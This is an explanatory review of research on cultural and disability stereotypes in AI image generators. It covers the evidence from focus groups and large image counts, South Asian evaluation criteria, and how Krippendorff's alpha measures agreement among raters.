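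Journalists have also reported caste bias in more recent products. In *OpenAI è molto popolare in India*, published in the Italian edition of *MIT Technology Review*, Christopher (2025) reported that caste prejudice pervades the models of OpenAI, whose second-largest market is India, and named ChatGPT and the video generator Sora. *Beyond Categories of Caste* (2026) argues that researchers should shift their focus from explicit markers, such as caste names, to how caste operates in everyday relations between people. A researcher following this advice could examine who sits, who serves and who cleans in images generated from prompts that don't mention caste.

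Evidence from newer systems therefore supports only some of the 2023 findings. The evidence is strongest for exaggerated traditional dress, Western defaults and the mixing of neighbouring cultures, which people from several countries found in Gemini in 2025. In their 2026 tests, Urman and colleagues found that bindis and dhotis appeared in pictures of India even without a prompt rewriter. The evidence on caste is more recent than the Dalit academic's comments, but it comes mostly from researchers and journalists rather than from group discussions with Dalits.

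The failures of recognition are the findings most likely to be out of date, since newer generators follow prompts much more closely. None of these later studies retested "Heer Ranjha" or Sadequain. Anyone could run those prompts on a current generator in a few minutes, but people who know the story and the paintings would need to judge the results.

Video generators can also get movement wrong. For The Markup's *Generative AI is eating culture* (2026), reporters tested video generators on dance and concluded that dancers were right, for now, to say that AI cannot duplicate their craft. A researcher would have to check whether the same generator can depict ballet well before treating a bad Odissi video as a cultural failure.

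### Effects on the people depicted

Participants in the 2023 study also described how misrepresentation affects them. Two Pakistanis said that media portrayals of Muslims as purely religious had led to tension and awkward moments when they travelled. An Indian woman said that people abroad often ask her whether India is full of slums, as in the film *Slumdog Millionaire*. A Bangladeshi participant grew up having to explain that Bangladesh has its own food, holidays and history.

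All of these experiences came from films and other older media. They explain why participants feared that image generators would make the same clichés seem normal, but they are not evidence that generators have already done so.

Other comments were reactions to the generated pictures themselves. A Pakistani participant said that AI represents the majority's view, and that this is "particularly disturbing" for people who do not fit it. The Irish evaluators in Kiden and colleagues' study laughed at pictures of families gazing adoringly at pints of Guinness. Their laughter alone would have suggested that the pictures were harmless, but one evaluator lamented that everybody must think the Irish do nothing but drink.

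Participants also predicted harms from these depictions. A Bangladeshi participant worried that children growing up abroad would lose their cultural identity because they are less attuned to the differences between Bangladesh and its neighbours. A Pakistani participant feared that without empowering pictures "we stop imagining ourselves to be what we are". A Ugandan evaluator expected the pictures of huts to put off tourists and hurt the economy. These are informed opinions, and none of the studies followed people over time to test them.

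Experiments can measure some effects on viewers. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes four experiments in which participants looked at six generated pictures and then answered a question about a group. Some saw uniform sets from the generator SDXL, such as only men or only bearded Middle Eastern men. Others saw sets from a more inclusive version, such as one where half the people were women. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

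On all four questions, people who had seen the inclusive sets gave less biased answers than those who had seen nothing. Whether the researchers attributed the pictures to AI or to an artist made no significant difference. So even six pictures can change what viewers say about a group immediately afterwards, and an "AI-generated" label may not prevent this. The experiments did not test whether the change lasts, or how seeing repeated portraits of bearded men affects a Middle Eastern man's self-image.

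## From what disabled people report to counts across many images

Group discussions can reveal a stereotype but not how often a generator produces it. Researchers have since measured some of the stereotypes that disabled people reported, in one case across more than 119,000 images.

### What disabled people reported

The 25 disabled people in Mack's 2024 focus groups discussed pictures from three widely used generators and kept finding the same few archetypes. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of separate stereotypes at 17. People in the pictures often looked sad, lonely or idle. Others had glowing, bionic body parts like a superhero's or looked as if they belonged in a horror film. One picture showed a person surrounded by clouds and a rainbow, as if about to die. The generators also drew assistive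 devices badly. One hearing aid resembled no real hearing aid, and one person held a white cane in their armpit.

Participants also objected to the use of the wheelchair to represent disability in general. A picture of a wheelchair user can be accurate, so the harm comes from the pattern across many images. If a request for "a disabled person" nearly always returns a wheelchair, the images leave out deaf people and people with epilepsy. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) cites US figures showing that 13.8% of adults have a cognitive disability and 12.2% a mobility disability, and many people with a mobility disability don't use a wheelchair.

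Most participants wanted ordinary pictures of disabled life, neither tragic nor inspiring, but they disagreed about sadness. Some thought it appropriate in a picture of a person with depression because it is part of the condition. Others thought it would turn the person into a caricature, so no single picture of depression could satisfy both groups.

The study by Bennett, Kane and Harrington reported harms that earlier research had not discussed, in which disability combined with race and class. The generators tended to make people white, and some depictions seemed tokenistic. Participants could find such problems because they wrote their own prompts. A standard prompt such as "a person with a disability" does not show what a generator produces when someone asks for a disabled person of a particular race. The terms participants used for themselves also matter for counts across many images,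 because the choice of term can completely change the image.

### Counting wheelchairs

In an early count across several popular generators, Tevissen (2024, *Disability Representations*) found that most pictures of disabled people showed them as old, sad and in manual wheelchairs. Later that year, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024, *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*) set out to reproduce the focus groups' findings automatically. They wrote six prompts, including "A person with a disability" and "A person with a chronic illness", and generated many pictures from each, mainly with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then used an object detector, software that labels and locates things in a picture, to list what each picture contained. The frequency of wheelchairs, for example, is the share of pictures in which the detector found one.

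For "a person with a disability", that share was close to 100%. The detector also found patterns for particular conditions. People with a chronic illness often lay in hospital beds with their faces covered. People with a limb difference usually wore shorts, which drew attention to the limb, and some had branch-like sticks that may have been poorly drawn crutches. The software found the sticks without being told to look for them, which is an advantage over checking a fixed list of stereotypes, but a person still had to look at the pictures to guess why the sticks were there.

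In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) used visual similarity instead. In July 2025 they generated 800 pictures, 100 each from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DALL-E 3 for each of four subjects: "a person with a disability", a person with mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. They then used CLIP, the model that converts pictures into lists of numbers, to compare the general pictures with each specific set. If a generator defaults to mobility impairment when the prompt names no specific disability, the general pictures should most resemble the mobility impairment set.

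| Average similarity to "a person with a disability" | SDXL | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A person with mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| A blind person | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| A deaf person | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Tian and colleagues measured the strength of the default by subtracting the average similarity for the other two groups from the similarity for mobility impairment. The difference was about 0.09 for SDXL and 0.05 for DALL-E 3, so the default was weaker in DALL-E 3 but still clear. This measure is less direct than counting wheelchairs because CLIP also responds to colours, lighting and backgrounds. Two sets of pictures could score as similar partly because both show people outdoors on a sunny day.

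The largest count comes from INCLUDE-BENCH, a benchmark that Lichtenberg and colleagues published in July 2026. Its 352 prompts describe a person either without mentioning disability or with one of seven terms: disabled, impaired, mobility impaired, blind, deaf, deafblind or mute. Eight prompts give only this description. Another 96 add an age, gender or race, 96 add a place such as a museum, and 152 add an activity such as reading a book. The researchers ran each prompt 20 times on each of 17 generators, producing 119,680 pictures. Fifteen of the generators were open, and the other two were Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini, both from 2025.

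Software cut out the largest person in each picture and sorted the cut-outs into ten clusters by appearance. A second model captioned them, and the researchers checked which words were common in each cluster. "Wheelchair" was common in two clusters, one containing mostly men, often in public places, and the other mostly women, often at home or in a café. Nearly all the pictures in both clusters came from prompts with the words "mobility impaired", "disabled" or "impaired".

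The published figures allow only a rough estimate of the share of pictures that contain a wheelchair. If each term had an equal share of the prompts, as the design implies, about 81% of the "mobility impaired" pictures and 73% of the "disabled" pictures fell into the two wheelchair clusters, compared with about 15% of the "impaired" pictures. The largest group of "impaired" pictures, about 19%, was in a cluster of mostly elderly men. Using "impaired" instead of "disabled" therefore removed most of the wheelchairs but introduced a different stereotype. A study's conclusion about wheelchairs would depend heavily on which of these words it tested.

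Lichtenberg and colleagues also found a problem with a common measure of quality. CLIP converts both text and pictures into numbers, so researchers often use it to score how well a picture matches its prompt. The two wheelchair clusters scored highest for matching a disability label, at 0.24 and 0.22, while the other eight scored between 0.16 and 0.20. These two clusters were also the least varied of the ten. A developer who adjusted a generator to raise its matching score could therefore make it draw even more wheelchairs.

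### Counting age, race and mood

Lichtenberg and colleagues used a model to estimate the age, gender and race of each person in the pictures. For each combination of the three, they divided its share of the pictures whose prompts mentioned disability by its share of the pictures whose prompts did not. A ratio of 1 means that mentioning disability did not change the group's share. For elderly white women, the ratio was 11.4 when the prompt used "disabled" and 19.6 when it used "mobility impaired". For young white women, the ratio was 0.31 when the prompt used "disabled".

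This supports the complaint that generators draw disabled people as old, but it doesn't show how much of the increase is a stereotype. Disability becomes more common with age, so an accurate generator would also draw more elderly people for these prompts. It would be better to compare the ages in the images with the real ages of disabled people.

The ratios also give some support to the finding that generators depict disabled people as white. Averaged over the seven terms, the ratio was higher for white men than for Asian men in every age group, such as 5.9 versus 3.2 among the elderly. But the ratios depend on a model's estimates of the race of invented people. They also don't measure tokenism, which depends on how a person is used in a picture, not just on whether they appear.

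Mood is harder to count than age. Tian and colleagues used two generators, SDXL and DALL-E 3, to make 100 pictures each of people with bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety disorders. They had a visual question-answering model describe the atmosphere of the setting, the overall mood and the person's emotion, and a text classifier labelled each answer positive, neutral or negative. The overall mood was labelled negative for 99.3% of the SDXL pictures and 88% of the DALL-E 3 pictures. The person's emotion was labelled negative for only 2.7% and 1%, so a researcher who had asked only about emotion would have reported that almost nobody looked unhappy.

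Three people recruited online then compared pairs of pictures, one from each generator, and chose the more negative one. They chose the DALL-E 3 picture in 66 of 93 judgements, although the software had rated SDXL as more negative. Tian and colleagues think the software relied mainly on faces, while people also noticed dark rooms and isolated figures. The results may also differ because the software counted how many pictures were negative, while people judged which of two pictures was more negative. A generator could produce slightly fewer negative pictures than another, but ones that are each much more negative.

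By both methods, pictures of mental disorders were more negative than pictures of blind, deaf or mobility-impaired people. Human raters chose the mental disorder as more negative in 46 of 48 judgements for SDXL and 41 of 48 for DALL-E 3. By the software's measure of overall mood, the gap was 65 percentage points for SDXL and 25 for DALL-E 3. This runs counter to Tian and colleagues' suggestion that DALL-E 3's stronger safeguards may have widened the gap. The two generators also differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show what effect the safeguards had.

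These numbers show that the generators usually gave images of mental disorders a gloomy mood. Some disabled people would consider that a caricature and others an accurate portrayal, so the numbers don't resolve the focus groups' disagreement about depression.

Lichtenberg and colleagues tried to measure a more general prejudice. Psychologists often describe stereotypes of a group by how warm and competent people believe its members are. The researchers used CLIP to convert words such as "confident" and "smart" into numbers, did the same for words such as "lazy" and "ignorant", and calculated the direction from the negative words to the positive ones. A picture's competence score is how far it lies in that direction, and they scored warmth the same way. Pictures for "mobility impaired", "disabled" and "impaired" scored lowest on both. Adding an activity to the prompt raised their competence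 scores.

The weakness of this score is that CLIP may have the same bias it is used to measure. If CLIP learned from the web to associate wheelchairs with incompetence, a respectful picture of a lawyer in a wheelchair would still get a low score. The researchers acknowledge that their measuring models have biases. Asking disabled people to rate a sample of the same pictures would help show whether low scores come from the pictures or from CLIP's bias.

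### What the counts confirmed and left out

| What disabled people reported | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchairs stand for all disability | Wheelchairs in pictures, similarity between sets, clusters | Confirmed by all four studies |
| People look sad | Mood labels and comparisons of pairs | Clear for mental disorders, but dependent on the question asked |
| Little variety in age and race | A model's guesses about each person | Far more elderly people, and some sign of a white default |
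| Needless medical settings | Hospital beds, by Abdel Magid and colleagues | Common for "a chronic illness" |
| Badly drawn or misused devices | Nothing | Unknown |
| Superheroes, horror and the afterlife | Nothing | Unknown |
| Loneliness, tokenism and class | Nothing | Unknown |

The counts give the strongest evidence about wheelchairs, partly because a wheelchair is large and easy for software to recognise. They also show that the problem occurs in generators the focus groups didn't see and with prompts that include context.

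Some of the gaps come from how the researchers prepared the pictures. Lichtenberg and colleagues isolated one person from each picture so that backgrounds wouldn't affect the clusters, but this also removed most of the evidence of loneliness or a hospital ward. They left out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because these are less visible. In Tian and colleagues' study, the mood test included mental disorders, but the test for a default did not. The studies therefore provide the least evidence about people whose disabilities are hard to see, who are also the people the wheelchair pictures erase.

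Other gaps exist because people must define a fault before a program can count it. An object detector can find a white cane but has no criteria for how a blind person holds one. Johnson and colleagues worked with blind people to write criteria for canes and braille devices, and Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) worked with disability organisations that assembled their own photographs as examples of good depiction. Faults in depicting class are harder still to define, because poor housing or old clothes may be accurate in one picture but become a cliché when repeated across a hundred.

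No disabled people checked the INCLUDE-BENCH pictures, and Tian and colleagues did not ask their three raters about disability. The counts can therefore confirm that a reported pattern exists, but not that disabled people mind every instance of it or that the patterns the software found are the ones that matter most to them.

### Teaching users to recognise stereotypes

Many people who generate pictures of disabled people are not disabled, such as a teacher making a flyer for an inclusive school. Mack and colleagues tested in 2026 whether the focus groups' findings could help such users. They set aside the stereotypes that appear only across a set of pictures, including the excess of wheelchairs, and sorted the remaining 12 into four groups:

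- pictures that invite pity
- extraordinary or extreme pictures
- pictures centred on healthcare or death
- pictures with inaccurate assistive devices

Two researchers wrote definitions and labelled pictures separately to see whether they agreed. For three of the groups, Cohen's kappa was between 0.74 and 0.79, which is fairly good. For healthcare and death, it was only 0.37, although the researchers gave the same label 90% of the time. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, so it can be low despite high agreement when a feature is rare and both people nearly always answer "absent".

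In the experiment, 103 people in the United States, 35 of them disabled, imagined that they were preparing a presentation about people with disabilities. Each saw ten DALL-E 3 pictures, eight of which contained a stereotype, and rated on a seven-point scale how well each picture represented the person and how likely they were to use it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of four conditions. Some read a page that explained the four groups with examples, and others saw feedback on each picture from a model judge, a multimodal language model that checks images in place of a person. Others got both, and a control group got neither. Everyone then rated the same pictures again.

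The teaching page made people less willing to use stereotyped pictures. The average rating of these pictures fell from 3.8 to 3.2 with the page alone and from 4.2 to 3.6 with the page and AI feedback together. In the statistical model, the page cut the odds of a higher rating by 46%. Ratings of the pictures without stereotypes did not fall, so the page did not make people suspicious of every picture. The AI feedback had no significant effect, and neither the page nor the feedback significantly changed ratings of how well the pictures represented people.

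Written comments show that some participants spotted stereotypes, which the ratings do not directly measure because nobody had to name one. Two participants lowered their rating of a picture of a blind person in a blindfold from 7 to 1. Another noticed that a picture of a woman with epilepsy suggested a life of suffering, but lowered the rating only from 6 to 5. The page also made people less confident in their judgement, perhaps because they learned that the subject was more complicated than they had thought.

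The AI feedback was often wrong. Mack and colleagues report that the model judge agreed with the researchers about 80% of the time on whether a given stereotype was present. But they chose ten of the 50 pictures for each group, so a judge that always answered "absent" would also have scored 80% if each stereotype had appeared only in its own ten. The judge found no stereotype at all in 17 of the 40 stereotyped pictures, and it found a stereotype in two of the ten pictures that had none.

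When the feedback was wrong, participants still changed their ratings to match it slightly more than half the time. One participant raised a stereotyped picture's score because "no stereotypes were found", while remarking that AI can make mistakes. For users who know little about disability, being wrongly told that a picture has no stereotypes may be worse than getting no feedback, because it gives them a reason to ignore their own doubts.

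The feedback could also contradict a disabled person's experience. In separate interviews with ten people, one woman with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) kept generating pictures until one showed the anger and stress she had experienced. The model judge flagged the picture as inviting pity, and she disagreed. The focus groups had already argued over such cases, but the judge applied a simple rule against pictures of suffering.

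Many participants also did not share the aim of avoiding stereotypes. They wanted the person to "look disabled", and one wrote that "the wheel chair was all I needed to make my decision". The lowest-rated stereotype-free picture showed a person with bipolar disorder at a grocery store, and participants mainly complained that the person did not look disabled enough. Some wanted to see people struggling or needing help. Disabled participants tended to rate stereotyped pictures lower than other participants did, though the sample was too small to test this difference. Even if a generator offers varied pictures, users like these may still choose the one with a wheelchair.

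### Rewording prompts as a remedy

Developers and researchers often suggest that users who dislike a picture should write a better prompt. This mostly failed for participants in the study by Bennett and colleagues, but interviews by Mack and colleagues help explain when it works. One participant asked for "a person with one arm" and got people with an arm in a cast or sling, but asking for "a person with a prosthetic arm" solved the problem. Another expected a request for a neurodivergent drummer to return a young man. It did, so she asked for a grandmother playing in her first orchestra concert.

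Rewording a prompt fails when the generator cannot draw what the user wants. One participant, who had worked as a nail technician, had learned from a blind client that some blind people put a finger inside a glass to feel when it is full. She asked for a picture of a blind woman pouring milk this way and kept adding detail, but none of the five pictures showed it. The failures made her doubt what she had correctly learned, and she finally said, "maybe it's not a thing."

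Users also need the right words to get the image they want. One man wanted an image of a blind person with a white cane but kept getting a wheeled walking frame, and he didn't know what either device was called. A disabled user would often know the term, but would still have to do extra work to get an ordinary picture of someone like themselves.

Abdel Magid and colleagues demonstrated a more technical method called negative prompting. At each step of removing noise, many generators make one estimate guided by the prompt and another guided by an empty prompt, and move the picture away from the second. If the user replaces the empty prompt with "wheelchair", the picture moves away from wheelchairs. The method only works with generators that accept a negative prompt, and the user has to know what to exclude. It also doesn't specify which disability to show instead.

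A user who asks for one picture and gets one showing a wheelchair has no reason to suspect a pattern. The teaching page and the model judge could not reveal the pattern either, because they dealt only with single pictures. Participants in Mack's 2024 focus groups suggested that generators return several different pictures for each prompt. For "a disabled person", these might include someone signing, someone with a guide dog and someone with no visible sign of disability. They also suggested displaying the prompt with the picture, so that viewers would know a person is disabled even if the picture shows no wheelchair. The 2026 experiment included neither idea, so it is not known whether users would choose the less obvious pictures.

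## The criteria people use and how far they agree

Software can count the wheelchairs in a picture, but whether the picture invites pity depends on how viewers interpret it, and they may disagree. Qadri and colleagues (2025) asked 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India how they judge pictures of their own cultures. Kiden and colleagues had people from eight countries score such pictures, which makes it possible to measure how far members of the same community agree.

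### Thin and thick evaluation

The terms "thin" and "thick" come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used the example of a wink. A thin description of a wink includes only the fact that someone closed one eye, while a thick description includes what the person meant by it. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who applied the idea to the study of cultures, pointed out that the same movement could be a secret signal, a flirtation, a parody or a rehearsal. A close-up photograph of the eye would look the same in every case, so an observer has to know something about the people and the situation to tell which it is.

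A thin evaluation of a generated picture of a Pakistani street would check whether it contains shops, rickshaws and men in Pakistani clothes. A thick evaluation would examine what the picture suggests about Pakistan to someone who lives there. In Ryle's account of thick description, the thinnest description is only the bottom layer. Qadri and colleagues want researchers to do both kinds of evaluation. They object to using thin measures to answer thick questions, as when a researcher compares generated pictures with reference photographs and treats a high similarity score as proof that a culture is well represented.

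### Five criteria from South Asia

From the participants' written comments and the workshop discussions, Qadri and colleagues derived five criteria.

**Incorrectness** concerns things that exist in only one form. Sri Lankan participants tried to generate the Lotus Tower, the country's tallest structure, and could not get a correct picture. This is the one criterion that people can check with almost no cultural knowledge, because they can compare the picture with a photograph.

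**Missingness** is the absence of things that give a place its identity. One Sri Lankan participant noticed that the pictures never showed post offices, railway stations or beaches, although "we are an island". Another found the country's Naa and Bo trees missing. An outsider could check the pictures for such things, but would need a Sri Lankan to list them first.

**Specificity** means that details belong to the particular group or region in the prompt. An Indian participant viewing pictures of women in saris explained that Marathi saris differ from others, and thought the ones shown looked northern, or "mainstream India". A checker with a good illustrated guide to regional saris might notice the difference, but few similar guides exist for hairstyles or the way people sit.

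**Coherence** means that the parts of a picture fit together. In a picture of the Sinhalese new year, a participant saw Tamil clothes, lanterns that looked Chinese, and no symbol of the festival. Behaviour can also be incoherent. A Pakistani participant had never seen women wear jewellery at the Press Club, where they go to protest, and said the women in the picture looked as if they had come for a picnic. Details can also be out of date. A woman from Punjab said her mother and grandmother had covered their heads, but no village woman she saw now did. Checkers need to know how people use the clothes, the club and the headscarf to notice these problems, because each could be drawn perfectly.

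**Connotation** is what a picture suggests beyond its literal subject. Pakistani participants objected that every man in a set of pictures had a beard, which they associated with Western stereotypes. One pointed out that his own beard was small and that another man in the workshop had none. An outsider could count the beards but might not know they would cause offence.

The criteria overlap. The new-year picture is incoherent, lacks something that should be there, and contains details from the wrong group, so a researcher counting faults under each criterion would need rules for such cases. Qadri and colleagues did not ask participants to rate pictures on the five criteria, so the workshops do not show which ones matter most to people. Thirty of the 37 participants were under 35, and older people might have objected less to pictures that seemed out of date or more to ones that seemed too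 modern.

At least one criterion, missingness, matters well beyond South Asia. For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) paid people in ten countries to rate 3,637 generated pictures of subjects such as greetings, festivals and family life. When a picture fell short, raters said whether the problem was with something the prompt stated or something they would expect without being told, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. About two-thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned things the prompt stated, compared with about a third from Japan and Iran. Most complaints from those two countries were about unstated things such as rituals, clothes and local settings. A check that compares a picture only with its prompt would therefore miss a larger share of the complaints from Japan than from Canada.

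### Flattering or realistic pictures

Participants who noticed the same details could still want different pictures. The Pakistani participants who defended showing stray cats and electricity poles objected to "very clean" pictures of their cities. Participants in the same workshop also debated pictures of Pakistani women in traditional clothes, which some thought made the country look backward. One woman replied that a picture should represent the culture and not "a small minority of women". A man answered that all the pictures showed the same culture, and that one of the four could show a woman from "a modern society".

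The woman had said that she didn't expect to see a crop top in a picture of a bazaar, "even though that is very me", so she was not defending her own way of dressing. Researchers therefore cannot predict what people want from a picture by asking how they live. Both speakers knew that some Pakistani women wear Western clothes, but they had different views about what a picture of "Pakistani women" is for, so better knowledge of Pakistan will not resolve the disagreement.

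Qadri and colleagues call this an ontological disagreement, meaning one about what an image represents and should represent. They distinguish it from a gap in knowledge, which people can fill by telling one another facts. When participants from different regions explained how they celebrate Nauroz, for example, the others learned from them. The discussion about women's clothes helped people form their views, but sharing facts couldn't settle the disagreement.

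### Judgements that people could not explain

Some participants were sure that a picture was wrong but couldn't say why. Two Indians and a Sri Lankan said "there's a vibe", and a Pakistani said "there's an energy". In the workshops that Kiden and colleagues held before their evaluation, a Swiss participant found the generated images "unsettling" and "kind of off". Kiden and colleagues compare this to what the psychologist Eugene Gendlin called a "felt sense", an awareness of something before one has words for it.

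Such judgements may rest on real knowledge. People can recognise an ungrammatical sentence in their first language without being able to state the rule, and they may recognise a wrong posture or hairstyle in the same way. But the Swiss participant also wondered whether she was biased because she knew that AI had made the pictures. Researchers could test this by mixing in real photographs of similar scenes without telling participants which were which. If people found the photographs just as unsettling, their unease would be weak evidence of how the generator depicts their culture.

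Researchers cannot include a criterion in a checklist if nobody can put it into words, but they can still record people's feelings about an image as a rating and later ask whether other members of the community share them.

### Why Kiden and colleagues gave up on a benchmark

Kiden and colleagues reviewed 27 studies and listed what researchers use as stand-ins for culture. They sorted these into demographic features such as nationality, material things such as food and clothing, and non-material things such as festivals. Workshop participants then added many more, including gait, tribal marks, oral traditions and the names of rivers. Kiden's team had meant to turn the list into a benchmark.

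Workshop participants said that whether a depiction is suitable depends on its use, for example in a history book or a fantasy novel, and that judging it takes someone from the culture. One participant argued that heritage is "community-based", so researchers can learn how well a system works only by going back to the communities. Participants accepted that some elements can be counted or marked present or absent, but they feared that a test based on those elements would in effect rig the result by leaving out how people felt. A generator could include the right food, clothes and building and still produce a picture that the people it depicts disliked.

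Kiden and colleagues acknowledge that giving up the benchmark had a drawback, because rankings draw attention to faults and give companies a reason to fix them. Their final procedure still uses fixed prompts and numerical scores, as originally planned, but they abandoned the idea that one test could suit every culture and that anyone could apply it.

The procedure has six steps:

1. **Positionality.** Each evaluator writes a short statement of who they are, including their age and cultural membership.
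2. **Text prompts.** The group chooses its themes and fixes the exact wording of each prompt.
3. **Initial reflection.** Each evaluator writes down what a picture should and should not include.
4. **Image generation.** Someone generates at least three pictures from each prompt.
5. **Evaluation.** Each evaluator compares every picture with their written expectations and scores it in a spreadsheet.
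6. **Final reflection.** Evaluators from the same culture discuss the pictures together.

If evaluators write down what they expect before they see the images, readers can check the scores against those expectations. For example, an evaluator who expected a modern kitchen and then marked down a picture with a thatched hut was applying a standard set in advance, whereas someone who saw the hut first may only then have decided that it was a problem.

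Evaluators entered seven ratings in the spreadsheet. They used five-level scales to say whether the picture responded to the prompt, reflected real life and was coherent, and to rate their satisfaction and emotional reaction. They answered yes or no to whether it contained stereotypes and whether it had demeaning connotations, and named any they found. They could also explain their scores in comments.

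Three of the 13 prompts were about people, five about material things such as breakfast or a landmark, and five about non-material things such as a birthday party or a young person greeting an old person. For each country, one researcher and two outside evaluators judged 39 of the 312 pictures.

### What the raters found

The raters found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and demeaning connotations in about half of those, so they found more than a third of all the pictures demeaning. The rates varied widely by subject. Raters called only 15% of the breakfast pictures demeaning, while pictures of birthday parties had the highest rates of both stereotypes and demeaning content.

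Countries differed even more. Ugandan raters called 60% of their pictures demeaning, compared with 3% for Nigerian raters. The Swiss raters found a stereotype in every picture but called none demeaning. They said the pictures matched an idealised Switzerland that the country promotes, partly to attract tourists, whereas the Ugandans had feared that pictures of huts would keep tourists away. A stereotype is easier to accept when it flatters its subjects and they helped create it. This supports asking about stereotyping and demeaning content separately, as the spreadsheet did.

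Swiss and Qazaq raters both reported fairly neutral emotions about the pictures they rated, although the Swiss raters found none demeaning and the Qazaq raters found a relatively high proportion demeaning. Asking only how the pictures made people feel would have missed this difference.

The 75% figure shouldn't be taken as a general rate for image generators. In the ten-country study by Nayak and colleagues, raters flagged stereotypes in only 10% to 16% of pictures, depending on the generator. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different generators, and some of Kiden and colleagues' prompts asked for a "typical" family or a "traditional" celebration. Kiden and colleagues also showed raters three pictures per prompt, whereas Nayak and colleagues generated only one per prompt from each generator, which they acknowledge makes stereotypes harder to identify.

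### How Krippendorff's alpha works

To measure agreement within each country, Kiden and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha. Like Cohen's kappa, it discounts the agreement expected by chance, but it also works with more than two raters, with missing answers and with ordered scales. The formula is:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two raters, Meg and Owen, each judge ten items. The items could be pictures, with the raters judging whether each one contains a stereotype.

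| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meg | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Owen | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

Meg and Owen disagree about pictures 1, 3, 6 and 9, so the observed disagreement is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two answers drawn at random from all 20, without replacement, are different. Six answers are "yes" and 14 are "no", so this probability is 2 × 6 × 14 ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.44. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.44, or 0.095 if the 0.44 is left unrounded. The raters agree on 60% of the pictures, which is hardly better than chance.

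An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree no more than they would by chance. A value below 0 means they disagree more than they would by chance, either systematically or because the sample is small. For ordered scales, the formula gives more weight to larger gaps between ratings, so "strongly agree" against "disagree" lowers alpha more than "strongly agree" against "agree". According to the online guide *5.1 Inter-Coder Agreement*, Krippendorff proposes 0.80 or 0.67 as the threshold for reliable results.

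Like kappa, alpha can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. If Meg had found one stereotype in the ten pictures and Owen none, they would have agreed about nine pictures, and the observed disagreement would be 0.10. But with only one "yes" among their 20 answers, the expected disagreement would also be 0.10, so alpha would be 0. If neither had found any, both disagreements would be 0, and alpha would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero. *ReCal error log entry #1* (2008), a note on an online calculator for such statistics, originally gave alpha as 1 in this case and was corrected in 2009.

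### Reading the agreement figures

Kiden and colleagues calculated alpha for each of the seven ratings and then averaged the results for each country.

| Country | Average alpha | What Kiden and colleagues report about the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 0.53 | All women in the same age range |
| Ireland | 0.42 | All women in the same age range |
| Qazaqstan | 0.36 | |
| Switzerland | 0.29 | Two French speakers and one German speaker |
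| Uganda | 0.28 | |
| Mexico | 0.19 | |
| South Korea | 0.01 | Two aged 57 and one younger |
| Nigeria | −0.06 | Two men living abroad and one woman living in Nigeria |

No group reached 0.67. The Pakistani raters agreed moderately well, while the South Korean and Nigerian raters agreed about as much as people answering at random would. But with only three raters per country, one unusually strict or lenient person can change the result, so we can't conclude from the table that Pakistanis in general agree more than Nigerians do.

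Agreement also varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. Irish raters agreed well about whether pictures reflected real life (alpha 0.73) but hardly at all about stereotypes (alpha 0.01). Almost everyone can recognise a leprechaun hat, so the raters may have disagreed about when one counts as a stereotype.

The Swiss average is particularly misleading. Kiden and colleagues report an alpha of 1.00 for both stereotypes and demeaning connotations, but the Swiss raters' answers to these two questions never varied, which makes alpha undefined. Without the two values, the average falls from 0.29 across seven questions to 0.01 across five. The Swiss raters were unanimous about stereotypes, but this doesn't show whether they would distinguish a stereotyped picture from one without stereotypes, because they gave every picture the same answer.

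Nigeria's results have the opposite problem, a low alpha despite what may be high agreement. Alpha for demeaning connotations was 0.00, but the raters called only 3% of the pictures demeaning. If one of three raters flagged four of the 39 pictures and the other two flagged none, the average agreement between two raters would be about 93%, yet alpha would be −0.03. Researchers should therefore publish the share of matching answers and the share of "yes" answers alongside alpha.

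Larger studies also find modest agreement. Nayak and colleagues recruited at least 25 people in each of their ten countries and had three of them rate each picture. Alpha was 0.32 for how well pictures matched their prompts, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score, which is similar to or better than in earlier studies of the same kind. Small groups alone therefore don't explain the low figures in Kiden and colleagues' study. Nayak and colleagues also point out that varied groups of raters tend to agree less than uniform ones, so a researcher could probably raise alpha by recruiting similar raters, but would learn less about the community.

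### Why people disagree

Artstein argues in a chapter on agreement between annotators that a single agreement figure can hide several causes. He recommends using such figures to look for patterns in the data, not just to accept or reject an annotation scheme. The comments people write beside their scores make this possible.

**Region.** Three Swiss evaluators scored the coherence of the picture of a man in Bavarian lederhosen. The two French speakers gave it 5 and 4 out of 5, and the German speaker gave it 1. The German speaker was right, and the other two disagreed because they lacked the relevant knowledge.

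**Age.** In the South Korean group, only the youngest evaluator called several pictures demeaning; the two 57-year-olds did not. She said that giving the faces double eyelids, a crease that Korean beauty standards favour, reinforced discrimination based on looks. In the ten-country study, people over 44 gave pictures lower scores for matching the prompt, averaging 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.75 for those under 25. When Nayak and colleagues split the raters at random, the gap was only 0.01. The largest difference was in Chile, where the older group averaged 0.45 and the youngest 0.77. Since the Chilean raters were 31 on average, the older group's score may depend on very few people.

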